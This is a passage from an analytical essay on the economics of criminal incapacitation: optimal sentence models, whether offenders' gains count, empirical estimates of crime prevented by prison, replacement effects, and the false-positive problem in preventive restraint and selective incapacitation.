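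For the same reason, there is no enhancement for a person who wants to commit only one particular crime. Prison would take away their freedom but no gains from later crimes, so if they gain more than 2*d* from the crime, the threat of prison won't deter them even if they are certain to be caught.

### Sentences for lifelong offenders

People in Shavell's model have only two opportunities to offend. Miceli (2009), in *Deterred or Detained?*, models people who live forever and can offend whenever they are free. Each person has a fixed gain *g* per year from crime. Offenders receive this gain until the police arrest them, serve *s* years in prison, and face the same choice on release. Anyone who finds the first crime worthwhile will therefore offend whenever they are free, and everyone else will never offend.

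Let *δ* be the loss from a year in prison, *r* the rate at which the offender discounts the future, and *p* the rate of capture, so that an offender stays free for 1/*p* years on average. Crime pays if

*g* ≥ (*pδ*/*r*) × (1 − e^(−*rs*)).

Suppose that offenders stay free for two years on average, regard each year in prison as a loss of $20,000, and discount the future at 5 percent a year. A five-year sentence then deters anyone whose crimes would bring in less than about $44,000 a year. A life sentence raises the threshold to $200,000, but people who could make more than that from crime would still offend. So even if everyone is rational, the threat of prison deters only some people, and the state may want to hold the others.

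If the behaviour of the second group is fixed, the choice of sentence reduces to the basic rule. If *h* is the harm per year of freedom and *c* is the state's cost per year of prison, Miceli's formula for the lifetime cost of one offender amounts to a weighted average of *h*/*r*, the harm from leaving the person free forever, and *c*/*r*, the cost of holding them forever. A longer sentence moves weight from the first to the second. The state should therefore imprison the offender for life if *c* is less than *h*, and not at all if *c* is greater.

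The answer is less simple once the length of the sentence also affects how many people offend. A longer sentence deters a few more people, which spares their victims and saves the cost of punishing them. For everyone who still offends, each additional year in prison costs the state *c* and the prisoner *δ*. It also takes away the prisoner's gain from crime and prevents the harm, so the net cost of the year is

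*c* + *δ* + *g* − *h*.

A theory of deterrence alone includes only *c* + *δ*. Adding incapacitation makes the best sentence longer if undeterred offenders gain less, on average, than their victims lose, and shorter if they gain more. Suppose a group of thieves makes $60,000 a year and does $100,000 of harm. Keeping them in prison for another year prevents a net loss of $40,000, which offsets part of the cost of prison. If they did only $30,000 of harm, another year in prison would prevent a net gain of $30,000, and the state should release them sooner.

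Both situations can arise because prison is an expensive way to deter. As Miceli explains, shortening the sentence reduces the cost per prisoner but increases the number of prisoners, so the cheapest sentence may deter too few people or too many. Fines avoid this problem. If a crime does $500 of harm and the police catch half the offenders, a fine of $1,000 deters everyone who would gain less than $500. Those who still offend gain more than their victims lose, so there is no reason in the model to confine them. Miceli therefore finds a use for prison, and so for incapacitation, only if offenders are too poor to pay the fine.

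Miceli also lets the state choose how many offenders to catch. If prison is the only penalty, the best sentence is then life for a first conviction, because a longer sentence allows the state to spend less on police. He adds that fairness might require a shorter maximum sentence. The result depends on the assumption that prisoners never become less dangerous, whereas under the basic rule the state would release many of them as they age.

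### Should the offender's gain count?

Shavell's 2014 model and Miceli's combined model both count the offender's gain as a benefit to society, so the net harm from a crime is only the victim's loss minus that gain. This implies that a thief should leave prison sooner because theft pays so well, which few people would accept.

The premise goes back to Becker (1968), who notes that theft and fraud are, on the surface, mere transfers, because the criminal gains what the victim loses. Miceli (2021), in *Should Offenders’ Gains Be Counted?*, traces the dispute that followed. Becker saw crime as one of many activities that harm other people, like pollution, and economists usually weigh the polluter's gain against the damage. Stigler replied in 1970 that there was no evidence that society values the satisfaction someone gets from murder, rape or arson. He suspected that Becker had included the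 gain partly because, without it, his theory gave no obvious reason to stop raising penalties.

Lewin and Trumbull took the objection further in 1990, arguing that calling an act criminal already expresses a judgement that it has no social value, and that the stigma of conviction teaches people this. The economist David Friedman objected that this assumes what the analysis should establish. If we first sort people into the deserving and the undeserving and then ignore the benefits to the undeserving, every rule against them looks efficient.

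Some crimes support Becker's side. Miceli mentions a man who speeds to get his pregnant wife to hospital and a lost hiker who breaks into a cabin for food and shelter. Most people would agree that these benefits matter, and a law that deterred such acts completely would do more harm than good. Miceli is also reluctant to exclude offenders' gains because the law decides who counts as the offender. If cattle stray into a field, the state can protect the farmer's crops from the rancher or the rancher's cattle from the farmer, and whoever loses that decision becomes the potential criminal. People who break unjust laws in protest are an even harder case for anyone who thinks a criminal's gain can never count.

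Other economists have sought a compromise. Shavell proposed in 1985 that society could give little weight to an offender's enjoyment of the victim's suffering, but credit a benefit such as arriving somewhere on time. *Crime and Punishment Social Welfare Analysis* generalises this by giving victims, offenders and other citizens different weights. The optimal punishment and probability of capture both rise with the weight on victims and fall with the weight on offenders.

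Curry and Doyle argue in *Social Welfare and the Benefits to Crime* that the controversy is an artefact of restrictions in the standard model. That model, they explain in *Integrating Market Alternatives into the Economic Theory of Optimal Deterrence* (2016), assumes that people get what they want by crime or not at all. But someone who wants a car can also buy one. Miceli reports that when such a legal alternative exists, maximising everyone's welfare, including the offender's, is equivalent to minimising the costs of crime. This largely resolves the dispute for theft. Miceli points out that it does not do so for murder or arson, because a murderer cannot buy the same satisfaction from a willing seller.

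According to Miceli, most economists think that excluding the offender's gain changes only how much enforcement is best. For undeterrable offenders, however, it can also determine whether anyone should be imprisoned at all. In the earlier example, a crime did harm of 200 and a life sentence cost 50. If the gain counts, incapacitation is worthwhile only for offenders who gain less than 150. Under this rule, an offender who gains 160 should go free, although the victim suffers just as much. A large gain therefore makes deterrence fail and, if counted, also weakens the case for incapacitation. If the gain were greater than the harm, the crime would count as a net benefit.

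Excluding the gain removes this effect. For the offenders in the example who gain 50, each capture would save 150 instead of 100, and the best chance of capture would rise from 50 to 75 percent. For consistency, Miceli also excludes the prisoner's suffering, which would raise the saving to 190 and the best chance to 95 percent. But a society can refuse to value a murderer's satisfaction and still count the murderer's suffering in prison as a harm.

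In Miceli's combined model, excluding the gain and the suffering also makes the best prison sentences simpler. If an offender does more harm per year than prison costs, the best sentence is the longest possible one, starting with the first conviction, because incapacitation and deterrence both favour a longer term. If the harm is less than the cost of prison, a limited sentence may still be worthwhile as a deterrent. Miceli thinks the first case comes closest to explaining laws that imprison repeat offenders for life after a third conviction, though he admits that his model gives no reason to wait for the third, or even the second.

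Excluding the offender's gain seems the better choice for violent crimes and other grave offences. Friedman's objection has force when legislators are deciding what to prohibit, but much less once they have prohibited an act because it harms victims. The basic rule compares *h*(*t*) with *c* and so already leaves the gain out, which means it does not favour offenders for wanting something very badly.

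### The offence that comes first

The basic rule depends only on the harm a person would do, so, as Polinsky and Shavell note, it could logically justify confining someone who has not committed any crime. But in the two models that also include deterrence, incapacitation always comes after a first offence. In Shavell's model, prison can prevent a crime only in the second period of a person's life, after a crime in the first. In Miceli's, offenders go on doing harm until the police catch them, and prison prevents harm only after that. This sequence fits burglary reasonably well, because the first offence is one of many and usually not the worst. Even for burglary, imprisonment prevents less harm than the models suggest if other burglars replace those who are locked up.

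The order of the offences matters much more if the first does most of the harm. Suppose that the undeterrable people in the earlier example begin with a crime that does harm of 1 million, while the second still does harm of 200. The additional harm is the same whether the state catches nobody, half the offenders or all of them, so it doesn't change the best policy. The best chance of capture is still 50 percent, and enforcement still saves only 25. If there were no second crime, incapacitation would give the state no reason to imprison anyone, however terrible the first crime had been. Deterrence might still justify punishing the offender as a warning, but only to people whom a threat could influence.

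Incapacitation can still greatly reduce the risk if the decisive offence usually fails, because a failed attempt reveals the danger and the state can then prevent the next one. Suppose someone is willing to try twenty times, with a 5 percent chance of success each time. If nobody intervenes, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 64 percent. If the police have a 50 percent chance of catching the person after each failure and hold them permanently once caught, it falls to about 10 percent. If they always catch the person after the first failure, it falls to 5 percent.

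No sentence can reduce the risk below 5 percent, because that is the chance that the first attempt succeeds. To lower that chance, the state must either make the attempt less likely to work or confine the person before they have tried anything.

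## How much crime incapacitation prevents

To decide whether imprisoning someone is worth the cost, a government needs to know how many crimes that person would commit if free. Nobody can observe that number, so researchers have estimated it from a formula, from prisoners' own accounts, and from sudden changes in law that raised or lowered the number of people in prison.

### The standard formula

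Many of the early estimates used a model that Avi-Itzhak and Shinnar published in 1973. Shinnar and Shinnar (1975), in *The Effects of the Criminal Justice System on the Control of Crime*, simplified it for policymakers and applied it to New York. It has four quantities:

- λ (lambda) is the number of crimes an offender commits per year while free.
- *q* is the chance that a crime leads to a conviction. (In the earlier formulas, *q* was the chance that an attempt succeeds.)
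- *J* is the chance that a convicted offender goes to prison.
- *S* is the average time actually served, in years, which may be much shorter than the sentence.

Between prison terms, the offender stays free for 1/(λ*qJ*) years on average, and then serves *S* years. The share of the criminal career spent in prison is therefore

λ*qJS* / (1 + λ*qJS*).

If the offender would have kept committing crimes at the same rate, this is also the share of crimes that prison averts. Someone who commits 10 crimes a year while free, has a 5 percent chance of going to prison for each, and serves two years each time will spend, on average, two years free for every two in prison. Here λ*qJS* equals 1, and prison averts half the crimes.

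The formula assumes that criminal careers are long compared with prison terms. If careers last only five years on average, some people are still in prison after they would have stopped offending anyway, and Shinnar and Shinnar's exact version gives 42 percent instead of 50. The model also assumes that all offenders have the same λ and that prison doesn't change how they behave after release. It leaves out deterrence by assuming that the number of offenders stays the same whatever the courts do.

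The product *qJS* is fairly easy to measure, because it equals the number of prisoners divided by the number of crimes per year. For murder, rape, robbery, assault and burglary together, Shinnar and Shinnar found that it fell in New York State from 0.13 years (about seven weeks) per reported crime in 1960 to 0.029 years (about a week and a half) in 1970. They admit they do not really know λ, though they think 10 is reasonable for some career crimes. If λ was 10, prison averted 57 percent of these crimes in 1960 and 22 percent in 1970. If it was 2, prison averted 21 percent in 1960 and 5 percent in 1970. In the same journal issue, David Greenberg concluded that incapacitation prevented at most 8 percent of crime, and perhaps as little as 1.2 percent.

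### Why each additional prisoner prevents less

Researchers tried to estimate λ by asking prisoners how many crimes they had committed before their arrest. Bushway, in *Incapacitation*, reports that the first such studies estimated that imprisoning one person for a year prevented almost 200 felonies. A few prisoners who claimed enormous numbers pulled up the average, and all the prisoners were describing the period just before prison, when they were probably most active. Later estimates settled at 15 to 20 serious crimes a year. Miles and Ludwig (2007), in *The Silence of the Lambdas*, doubt that more surveys would help, because the average will always depend on what a handful of convicted criminals say about themselves.

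Even a correct average for current prisoners would overstate how much crime a government could prevent by building more prisons. Offenders with a high λ risk arrest more often, so they are more likely to be in prison already. Imagine 100 offenders, of whom 90 commit 2 crimes a year and 10 commit 50. Each crime again carries a 5 percent chance of two years in prison. By the formula, about 15 of the less active group and 8 of the more active group are in prison at any time. The average prisoner would commit 19 crimes a year if free, while the average offender still at large commits 3. If the state doubles the time served, it holds about 11 more people, and imprisoning them prevents only about 5 crimes a year per person.

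American experience fits this pattern. Miles and Ludwig note that the prison population grew nearly sevenfold over about thirty years. Bushway cites Johnson and Raphael's estimate that one more prisoner prevented about two crimes a year between 1992 and 2004, far fewer than between 1978 and 1990. Laqueur describes a dramatic fall in New York City's crime as its prison and jail population also fell. Both could fall together if the people no longer in custody had a low λ, or if something else was reducing crime at the same time.

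### What happens when prisons empty or fill

Simple comparisons between places understate how much prison reduces crime, because places with more crime also imprison more people. Researchers look instead for changes in imprisonment that weren't caused by changes in crime. Steven Levitt used lawsuits over prison overcrowding in 12 American states. These states' prison populations had grown about 2 percent faster than the national average before the courts took over, and 2 to 4 percent more slowly afterwards. Miles and Ludwig report Levitt's finding that a 1 percent increase in prisoners reduced violent crime by 0.4 percent and property crime by 0.3 percent. A simple comparison in the same data gave a reduction of only 0.1 percent.

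On 1 August 2006 Italy released about 22,000 people, more than a third of its prisoners, by suspending the last three years of most sentences. Buonanno and Raphael found that theft and robbery rose immediately, then declined as the prisons refilled over the next two to three years. Violent crime showed no such clear break. They estimated that each released prisoner accounted for 18 reported crimes a year, while each new prisoner during the refilling seemed to prevent about 47. The released prisoners were 39 years old on average, and those who replaced them were younger and probably committed crimes more often. The second estimate is less certain because the prisons refilled slowly, and crime might have fallen for other reasons during that time.

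Dutch sentencing policy was much more selective. From 2001, judges could give the most prolific offenders about two years instead of two months. People sentenced under the law had 31 earlier convictions on average, and in one survey they admitted to 256 crimes a year, mostly to pay for drugs. Ten cities adopted the policy first, so Ben Vollaard could compare them with 21 that adopted it later. Holding one person prevented 3.66 thefts and burglaries a month, or about 44 a year, and violent crime did not change. But even with this selectivity, holding another offender had a quarter less effect in a city that held 20 percent of its prolific offenders than in one that held 9 percent.

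In 2011, after lawsuits over crowded prisons, California began keeping people convicted of less serious offences out of state prison. Lofstrom and Raphael estimated that each year of imprisonment avoided led to 3.8 more property crimes. David Roodman re-analysed the data in 2017 for the nonprofit Open Philanthropy and estimated 6.7, including 1.2 car thefts. Neither found a clear effect on violent crime.

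| Setting | People held or released | Crimes prevented per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, from 2001 | Prolific thieves | 44 |
| Italy, after the 2006 pardon | New prisoners | 47 |
| Italy, at the 2006 pardon | Over a third of all prisoners | 18 |
| California, from 2011 | People convicted of less serious offences | 3.8 to 6.7 |
| United States, 1992 to 2004 | The additional prisoner | 2 |

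The rows count somewhat different sets of crimes, so only the large differences mean much. Italy imprisoned about one person in a thousand before the pardon, and the United States about seven, which probably explains much of the gap between the two countries.

These figures may also include some deterrence. Burglars who had never been in prison might have concluded from the Italian pardon that burglary had become less risky. But the released prisoners faced a larger penalty for reoffending, because anyone who committed another serious crime within five years would also have to serve the suspended time. Drago, Galbiati and Vertova found that each additional month of suspended time reduced the chance of returning to prison within seven months by 0.16 percentage points, from about 11.5 percent. Prisoners with more time suspended had also served less of their original sentence, so the threat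 of a longer sentence may not explain the whole difference.

### Separating the two effects

Kessler and Levitt used timing to separate deterrence from incapacitation. In 1982, California voters passed Proposition 8, which lengthened sentences for certain serious crimes. Each earlier conviction for a serious crime added five years, or each earlier prison term added one year, whichever came to more. People convicted of these crimes almost always went to prison anyway, so at first the law imprisoned nobody who would otherwise have been free. The law could add incapacitation only after the old sentences would have ended, so any fall in crime before then must have come from deterrence.

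Kessler and Levitt compared the affected crimes with other crimes, in California and in the rest of the country. Miles and Ludwig report that the affected crimes fell by 4 to 8 percent relative to the other crimes in the first few years, and kept falling after that. Miceli adds that the fall over three years was twice that in the first year. Kessler and Levitt attributed more than half of the total reduction to incapacitation.

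Webster, Doob and Zimring objected that the affected crimes had peaked in California about two years before the vote, so the decline attributed to the law may already have been under way. They also thought the comparisons were poor, because the affected crimes were much more serious than the unaffected ones and California had much more crime than other states. Levitt replied that the estimate did not depend on California's own trend, and that the gap between the affected crimes and the comparisons had not been changing before the law. This answers the timing objection, but serious crime in California could still have followed its own course in the 1980s. The later fall is also hard to interpret, because it could be due to incapacitation or to deterrence that grew as more offenders learned about the law.

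Levitt used another test on data from American cities between 1970 and 1992. If robbery becomes riskier, deterrence should increase burglary because some robbers may switch to it, whereas locking up more robbers who also burgle houses should reduce both crimes. Levitt concluded that deterrence explained about three-quarters of the link between arrest rates and property crime. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Californian result, because arrest rates change the certainty of punishment, whereas Proposition 8 changed its length, and Miles and Ludwig note that criminals seem to respond more to certainty.

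A third test uses the birthday on which young people pass from juvenile to adult courts. Levitt found that crime fell by about 4 percent at that age in the states with the mildest juvenile systems, and rose by about 23 percent in those with the harshest. But Lee and McCrary, who had the exact birth dates of people arrested in Florida, found no sizeable drop. If juvenile prisons release many inmates on that birthday, crimes by those inmates could hide some deterrence.

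California's 1994 three-strikes law should have deterred crime if long sentences ever do. It imposed a sentence of at least 25 years to life for any felony committed after two convictions for serious or violent crimes. Helland and Tabarrok compared people who had two strikes with people who had been tried twice for such crimes but were convicted of a lesser offense in one of the trials. Those with two strikes were arrested about 15 percent less often after release. Helland and Tabarrok estimated that the law made the third sentence about four times as long as it would otherwise have been, so each 10 percent increase in length reduced crime by only about 1.2 percent.

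Roodman obtained their data and found reasons to doubt even this modest effect. The people with two strikes had fewer earlier arrests, an average of 7.6 against 8.5 for the comparison group, so they may already have been less active offenders. Almost all of the difference in arrests after release came from drug offences, for which the two-strike group had 31 percent fewer arrests. For the major violent and property crimes, the difference was 0.3 percent, indistinguishable from zero.

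### Harm after release

*Prison And Crime*, a later overview on the website Astral Codex Ten, counts Roodman's among three high-quality reviews of this research. Roodman re-analysed eight studies, found significant problems in seven, and substantially reinterpreted four. He concluded that longer sentences deter crime mildly at most. He also found that incapacitation does prevent crime, but that time in prison often makes people more likely to offend afterwards. People in prison can lose their jobs and their ties to law-abiding friends, and make new criminal friends.

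Some of the best evidence comes from courts that assign cases to judges more or less at random. Green and Winik followed drug defendants in Washington, DC, for four years. Defendants assigned to harsher judges spent more of that time in prison, where they could not be rearrested, yet police arrested them at least as often over the four years as defendants assigned to more lenient judges. Roodman found five studies that measured both incapacitation and later offending in the same setting. In four of them, the additional crime after release at least offset the crime that prison had prevented.

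Roodman's best estimate is therefore that additional imprisonment in the United States has no net effect on crime. The estimate applies to the people whom a slightly smaller prison system would release, so it does not imply that the country could safely empty its prisons. Roodman's employer was funding campaigns for less imprisonment. He also sets out the opposing case, in which longer sentences deter a little and prison improves behaviour after release. Some studies support that case. Bushway contrasts Harris County, Texas, where jail made people more likely to offend after release, with Norway, where prison made them less likely to.

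Newer work has not settled the dispute. *Prison And Crime* compares Roodman's review with one that Berger and colleagues published in 2021 for a group that favours tougher sentencing. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Impact of New York's Bail Reform* (2021) examined a law that took effect in January 2020 and reduced the use of money bail, which generally means fewer people wait for trial in jail. The study compared New York City with a weighted combination of other cities that had matched its earlier crime rates, and found little to no evidence of a significant effect on crime. This agrees with Roodman's estimate, but the pandemic began within three months of the law taking effect, which makes the comparison less reliable.

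A reform in Uruguay seems to point the other way. Prosecutors had often used pretrial detention, especially for repeat offenders. After new rules restricted it, the prison population fell and reports of less severe crimes rose. *Randomization Inference for Before-and-After Studies with Multiple Units* (2024) suggests weaker deterrence and weaker incapacitation as explanations. A thief who once expected to await trial in jail might now be released at once, which lowers the penalty and leaves the thief able to steal again.

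Roodman's cancellation does not apply to permanent confinement, because someone whom the state holds for life is never released to offend more. The cancellation is a serious objection to the two-year terms in the earlier example, which assumed that prison leaves λ unchanged.

### The replacement effect

When a drug dealer goes to prison, another dealer may take over the corner. Prison then keeps the first dealer from committing crimes outside, but the city has as many drug sales as before. *On the Usefulness of Controlling Individuals* (Ehrlich, 1981) explains this by treating crime as a market. Removing some offenders leaves more profitable opportunities for others, which attracts newcomers and encourages active offenders to commit more crimes.

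This can happen even without customers. If the police remove many burglars, householders may spend less on locks and alarms, and burglary becomes easier for those who remain. Let *α* be the percentage by which offences increase when the return to crime rises by 1 percent. Let *β* be the percentage by which opportunities for crime shrink when offenders require a 1 percent higher return. Ehrlich shows that the share of the initial reduction that survives replacement is

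*β* / (*α* + *β*).

If *α* and *β* are equal, removing enough offenders to cut crime initially by 10 percent ends up cutting it by 5 percent. For a drug market, *α* might be 4, because many people are willing to sell, and *β* might be 0.5, because addicted customers keep buying when prices rise. The same removal then cuts sales by only about 1 percent. These values are illustrative, but Kuziemko and Levitt estimated that a fifteenfold increase in the number of people imprisoned for drug crimes between 1980 and 2000 raised the street price of cocaine by just 5 to 15 percent.

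Ehrlich expects replacement to be strong for drugs, gambling, prostitution and loan sharking, which resemble ordinary businesses. He compares them to petrol stations. If the authorities close one, its competitors sell more. Replacement should be weaker for crimes against persons. When a man goes to prison for beating his wife, nobody takes his place. But Ehrlich adds that many murders and assaults arise from personal quarrels that are unlikely to recur, so incapacitating those offenders prevents little crime.

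Studies that follow individuals don't measure replacement, but its effect is included in studies that count all the crime in a city or country, like those of Italy and the Netherlands. The large effects on theft found in those studies suggest that other thieves did not fully replace the ones in prison, at least in the short run.

Ehrlich attributed most of prison's effect on crime to deterrence. For all major crimes in the United States in 1960, he estimated that 1 percent more imprisonment reduced crime by about 1 percent, and that incapacitation explained only about 3 percent of this reduction. He estimated the total reduction by comparing states, and Miles and Ludwig warn that economists of that period were often quick to infer causation from such correlations. If his total was too high, so was the share he credited to deterrence.

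Ehrlich's argument about who should be incapacitated does not depend on those figures. If offenders ignore incentives, *α* is zero. Threats don't deter them, but nobody is drawn in to replace the people removed, so incapacitation keeps its full effect. Ehrlich concludes that people who respond little to incentives need a different kind of punishment, not necessarily a lighter one.

### Offenders with very large prizes

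An offender whose gain exceeds the maximum feasible sanction may still respond normally to incentives. If other people want the same prize, removing one offender leaves the opportunity for the next, and replacement could be nearly complete. Replacement would be weak only if few others had the means to try, as when a single employee knows how to open a vault.

The closest evidence concerns organised crime. *Why Locking Up Cartel Members Does not Work* (2025) estimates that imprisonment averts only 9 percent of the crime cartel members could otherwise commit, partly because many reoffend. By the standard formula, 9 percent corresponds to about one year in prison for every ten years free. The estimate is rough because courts usually convict these people of a particular murder, kidnapping or extortion and seldom record that they belong to a cartel. The Italian pardon might have provided better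 evidence, but it excluded crimes related to the mafia and terrorism.

Cartel members also offend repeatedly, like the thieves in the other studies. Someone who would make one large attempt every ten years has a λ of 0.1. With a 5 percent chance of prison and two-year terms, prison averts 1 percent of such attempts under the formula. With certain conviction and twenty-year terms, it averts 67 percent, if the person would otherwise have kept trying indefinitely. But the formula counts a failed attempt and a catastrophe as one crime each, and every prison term in it begins after an offence. Natural experiments are unlikely to give better estimates, since even murder is often too rare for them to measure precisely.

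The weak deterrence in these studies is also a poor guide to cases where no feasible penalty outweighs the gain. A burglar who risks years in prison for a few hundred dollars probably does so because he thinks he is unlikely to be caught or doesn't think about the sentence, not because the money is worth the prison term to him.

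## Restraint before the first offence and its errors

Someone who plans to poison a city's reservoir needs to succeed only once, and a life sentence afterwards does not help the people who drank the water. If no threat would dissuade the poisoner, the state has to act before the offence, and it will then sometimes restrain people who would never have harmed anyone.

### The argument for acting first

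The argument has four steps:

1. A single offence would do so much harm that preventing later ones would matter little.
2. The offender would gain more from it than the maximum feasible sanction, so no threat will prevent it.
3. Incapacitation depends on what a person would do if free, so it does not require a past offence.
4. The state should therefore remove the ability to commit the offence beforehand, if this costs less than the harm it can expect to prevent.

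The second step is often the hardest to establish because it depends on guessing the preferences of someone who has not yet done anything. The conclusion also assumes that the target cannot be defended well enough to make an attempt pointless. If it can, deterrence by denial works without locking anyone up.

Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that the third step follows from the basic rule for confinement, but they note that in practice a harmful act may be a good basis for predicting later ones, which is a reason to wait for one before imprisoning anyone. Shavell adds that requiring an act probably makes it harder for the state to abuse its power. For example, an official who has to prove a burglary cannot jail a political opponent just by calling the opponent dangerous.

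The first of these reasons is weaker when the offence is decisive, because proof may not come until the disaster has happened. But lesser acts often come first. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, mentions people who brandish a gun before they shoot it, which gives the state evidence it can use to prevent the shooting. Similarly, a poisoner first has to obtain the poison. The worry about abuse, however, grows with the stakes, because a government that fears an enormous harm can justify confining people on very little evidence.

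Restraining people who have done nothing also weakens deterrence, because people then have less to lose by offending. Polinsky and Shavell illustrate this with corrupt police. If offenders face an expected fine of $1,000, but innocent people face one of $200 because officers might frame them, committing the offence adds only $800 to what a person can expect to pay. Confining harmless people by mistake weakens deterrence in the same way.

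Some critics would reject preventive restraint even if it worked well. Fusillo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Justice*, argues that there is no culpability without an act, and cites the Roman jurist Ulpian's principle that nobody is punished for their thoughts. This is a strong objection to punishing people for predicted crimes, but it has less force against restraint that carries no blame. A state that quarantines travellers exposed to a deadly infection isn't accusing them of anything, though it owes them decent conditions and perhaps compensation.

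### The break-even rule

Let *C* be the cost of restraining someone and *H* the harm that the person would do by offending. Restraint pays if the probability of the offence, multiplied by *H*, is greater than *C*. The probability must therefore be greater than

*C* / *H*.

If restraint costs 1 million and the offence would do 10 billion of harm, restraint breaks even when the probability of the offence is one in ten thousand. For a burglary that would do 2 million of harm, the break-even probability is one in two.

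This assumes that restraint is certain to prevent the harm. If it works only half the time, the break-even probability doubles to one in five thousand. It also doubles if there is an even chance that someone else would carry out the attack instead.

The rule also compares restraint only with doing nothing. Suppose a person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of committing the 10 billion offence. The expected harm is 10 million, so restraint at a cost of 1 million is better than doing nothing. But if the police could watch the person for 100,000 and stop 95 percent of real plots, the remaining expected harm would be 500,000. The cost of watching plus that harm would be 600,000, which is less than the cost of restraint, and a harmless person would stay free.

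### How many of the people restrained are harmless

Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, so an authority has to rely on a test, such as a questionnaire, a psychiatrist's opinion or a statistical score. Suppose a hypothetical test catches 90 percent of dangerous people but also flags 10 percent of harmless ones. In a population of one million, of whom 2 percent (20,000) are dangerous, the test flags 18,000 dangerous people and misses 2,000. It also flags 98,000 of the 980,000 harmless people, so about 84 percent of those flagged are harmless.

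The test is wrong about only one person in ten, but there are 49 harmless people for every dangerous one, so even a low error rate among them produces more flags than the dangerous people do. The problem gets worse as the danger becomes rarer:

| Share of people who are dangerous | Dangerous people flagged, per million tested | Harmless people flagged | Harmless share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
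| 2% | 18,000 | 98,000 | 84% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 99,900 | 99.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 99,990 | 99.9% |

In the last row, at least half of the people flagged would be dangerous only if the test flagged no more than about one in 11,000 harmless people. The same arithmetic applies to tests of anything else, including AI systems.

Restraint can be justified under the break-even rule even when a high share of the people flagged are false positives. In the first row, a flagged person has about a 16 percent chance of being dangerous, so restraint that costs 1 million is justified if the harm is above roughly 6.4 million. At that rate, five or six harmless people are held in custody for each dangerous one.

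These errors are also hard to learn from. If the authority releases someone who then commits a murder, the public usually finds out. If it confines someone who would have lived peacefully, the mistake is hard to detect, because a dangerous person who was successfully confined would also have committed no murder. Officials who want to avoid blame therefore have a reason to restrain too many people.

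### Greenwood's predictions

The best-known attempt to base confinement on predictions, Greenwood and Abrahamse's *Selective Incapacitation* (1982), began with people whom courts had already convicted. It used a survey of about 2,100 men in prisons and jails in California, Michigan and Texas. Half of those who admitted to robbery had committed fewer than 5 robberies a year, while the most active tenth had committed more than 87. If courts could tell the two groups apart, they could hold the most active robbers for longer and the others for less time.

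Greenwood and Abrahamse built a simple scale from seven yes-or-no items. A prisoner scored a point for each of the following:

- an earlier conviction for the same type of crime
- more than half of the previous two years spent behind bars
- a conviction before the age of 16
- time in a state or federal juvenile institution
- heroin or barbiturate use in the previous two years
- heroin or barbiturate use as a juvenile
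- work for less than half of the previous two years

Greenwood and Abrahamse classed anyone with four or more points as a high-rate offender. In California, the convicted robbers in this group reported an average of 31 robberies a year, against 2 for those with zero or one point. They estimated that longer terms for the high-rate group and shorter terms for everyone else could cut robbery in California by 15 percent while holding 5 percent fewer robbers. Lengthening all robbers' terms equally would require 25 percent more prisoners to achieve the same reduction. But in Texas, even a 10 percent cut in robbery would require 30 percent more robbers in custody, because prisoners there reported far fewer crimes.

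Visher reports in *The Rand Inmate Survey* that legislators in some states introduced bills based on the proposal in 1982 and 1983, before anyone had validated the scale on other offenders. Visher also describes weaknesses in the survey. In California and Michigan prisons, only 49 percent of the men originally selected took part. When the researchers checked prisoners' answers against official records, 44 percent of prisoners failed, though gaps in the records explained some of the failures.

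Another basic limitation of the scale was that it "predicted" crimes that the prisoners had already committed. Greenwood and Turner (1987), in *Selective Incapacitation Revisited*, therefore followed about 200 of the Californian prisoners for two years after their release. They measured accuracy as improvement over chance, where 0 percent is no better than guessing and 100 percent is the best possible result. The scale had scored 39 percent on the crimes that Californian prisoners reported from before their imprisonment, but it scored 24 percent on arrests after release. A shortened version scored 20 percent on a separate group of about 2,700 young men released from youth institutions. The former prisoners whom the scale classed as high-rate averaged 1.1 arrests a year, compared with 0.8 for the rest.

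But arrests may be a poor measure of crime. The predicted high-rate offenders were only a third to a half as likely as the others to be arrested for each crime they reported. Either they had exaggerated their crimes or they were better at avoiding the police. One man, whom Greenwood and Turner describe as very bright, had reported at least 137 robberies a year, but the police arrested him only about once every two years after his release. Greenwood and Turner concluded that their findings neither confirmed nor refuted the original study, but that the predictions were too poor to justify large differences in sentences.

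They also report a reanalysis by William Spelman, who corrected for extreme answers, criminal careers that end, and group robberies. He argued that the true effects were only about 5 percent of the original estimates, which would reduce a 15 percent fall in robbery to less than 1 percent. A much longer study, *Classification, Prediction, and Criminal Justice Policy* (1990), followed 2,454 Californian men from the early 1960s to 1989. It too found only modest predictive accuracy, and concluded that the data did not justify sentencing people in this way.

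Greenwood and Abrahamse expected complaints about false positives and replied that judges and parole boards already try to predict who is dangerous, but less accurately, and so give heavy sentences to even more low-rate offenders by mistake. This is a reasonable defence of replacing one prediction with another, if the new one is more accurate. It does not support confining people who have committed no crime, because they would be free without the prediction.

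Predicting a decisive first offence is also harder than predicting robbery. Greenwood and Abrahamse had detailed criminal histories, and robbery is common enough to show a pattern. They left murderers and sex offenders out of their analysis, partly because individual offenders commit these crimes so rarely that they are extremely difficult to predict. The most harmful offences have the lowest break-even probabilities, but usually nobody can estimate well how likely they are.

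### Could the rule justify restraining anyone?

If *H* is large enough, *C*/*H* becomes so small that almost anyone's probability of being dangerous might exceed it. The earlier test, applied to a million people of whom 2 percent are dangerous, clears 884,000 people, including 2,000 who are dangerous. Someone who passes therefore still has about a one-in-440 chance of being dangerous. If each dangerous person would do 10 billion of harm, the break-even probability is one in ten thousand, and under the rule everyone should be restrained, whatever their test result.

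These probabilities are implausibly high, which is part of the answer. If every person in a country of 100 million had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of causing a 10 billion disaster, the country should expect ten thousand such disasters. If it has suffered one in fifty years, the average chance per person over that period was about one in 100 million. The expected harm from an average person was then only 100, far too little to justify spending 1 million on restraint. To justify restraining someone, an authority therefore needs evidence that this person is thousands of times more dangerous than average.

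But a historical record doesn't help with a new kind of danger, and people are bad at judging very small probabilities. Polinsky and Shavell imagine offenders who treat every chance of punishment below 1 percent as if it were 1 percent. An official who did the same with a one-in-a-million risk of a 10 billion disaster would estimate the expected harm at 100 million instead of 10,000. The official would then approve restraint even if it cost a hundred times what it was worth.

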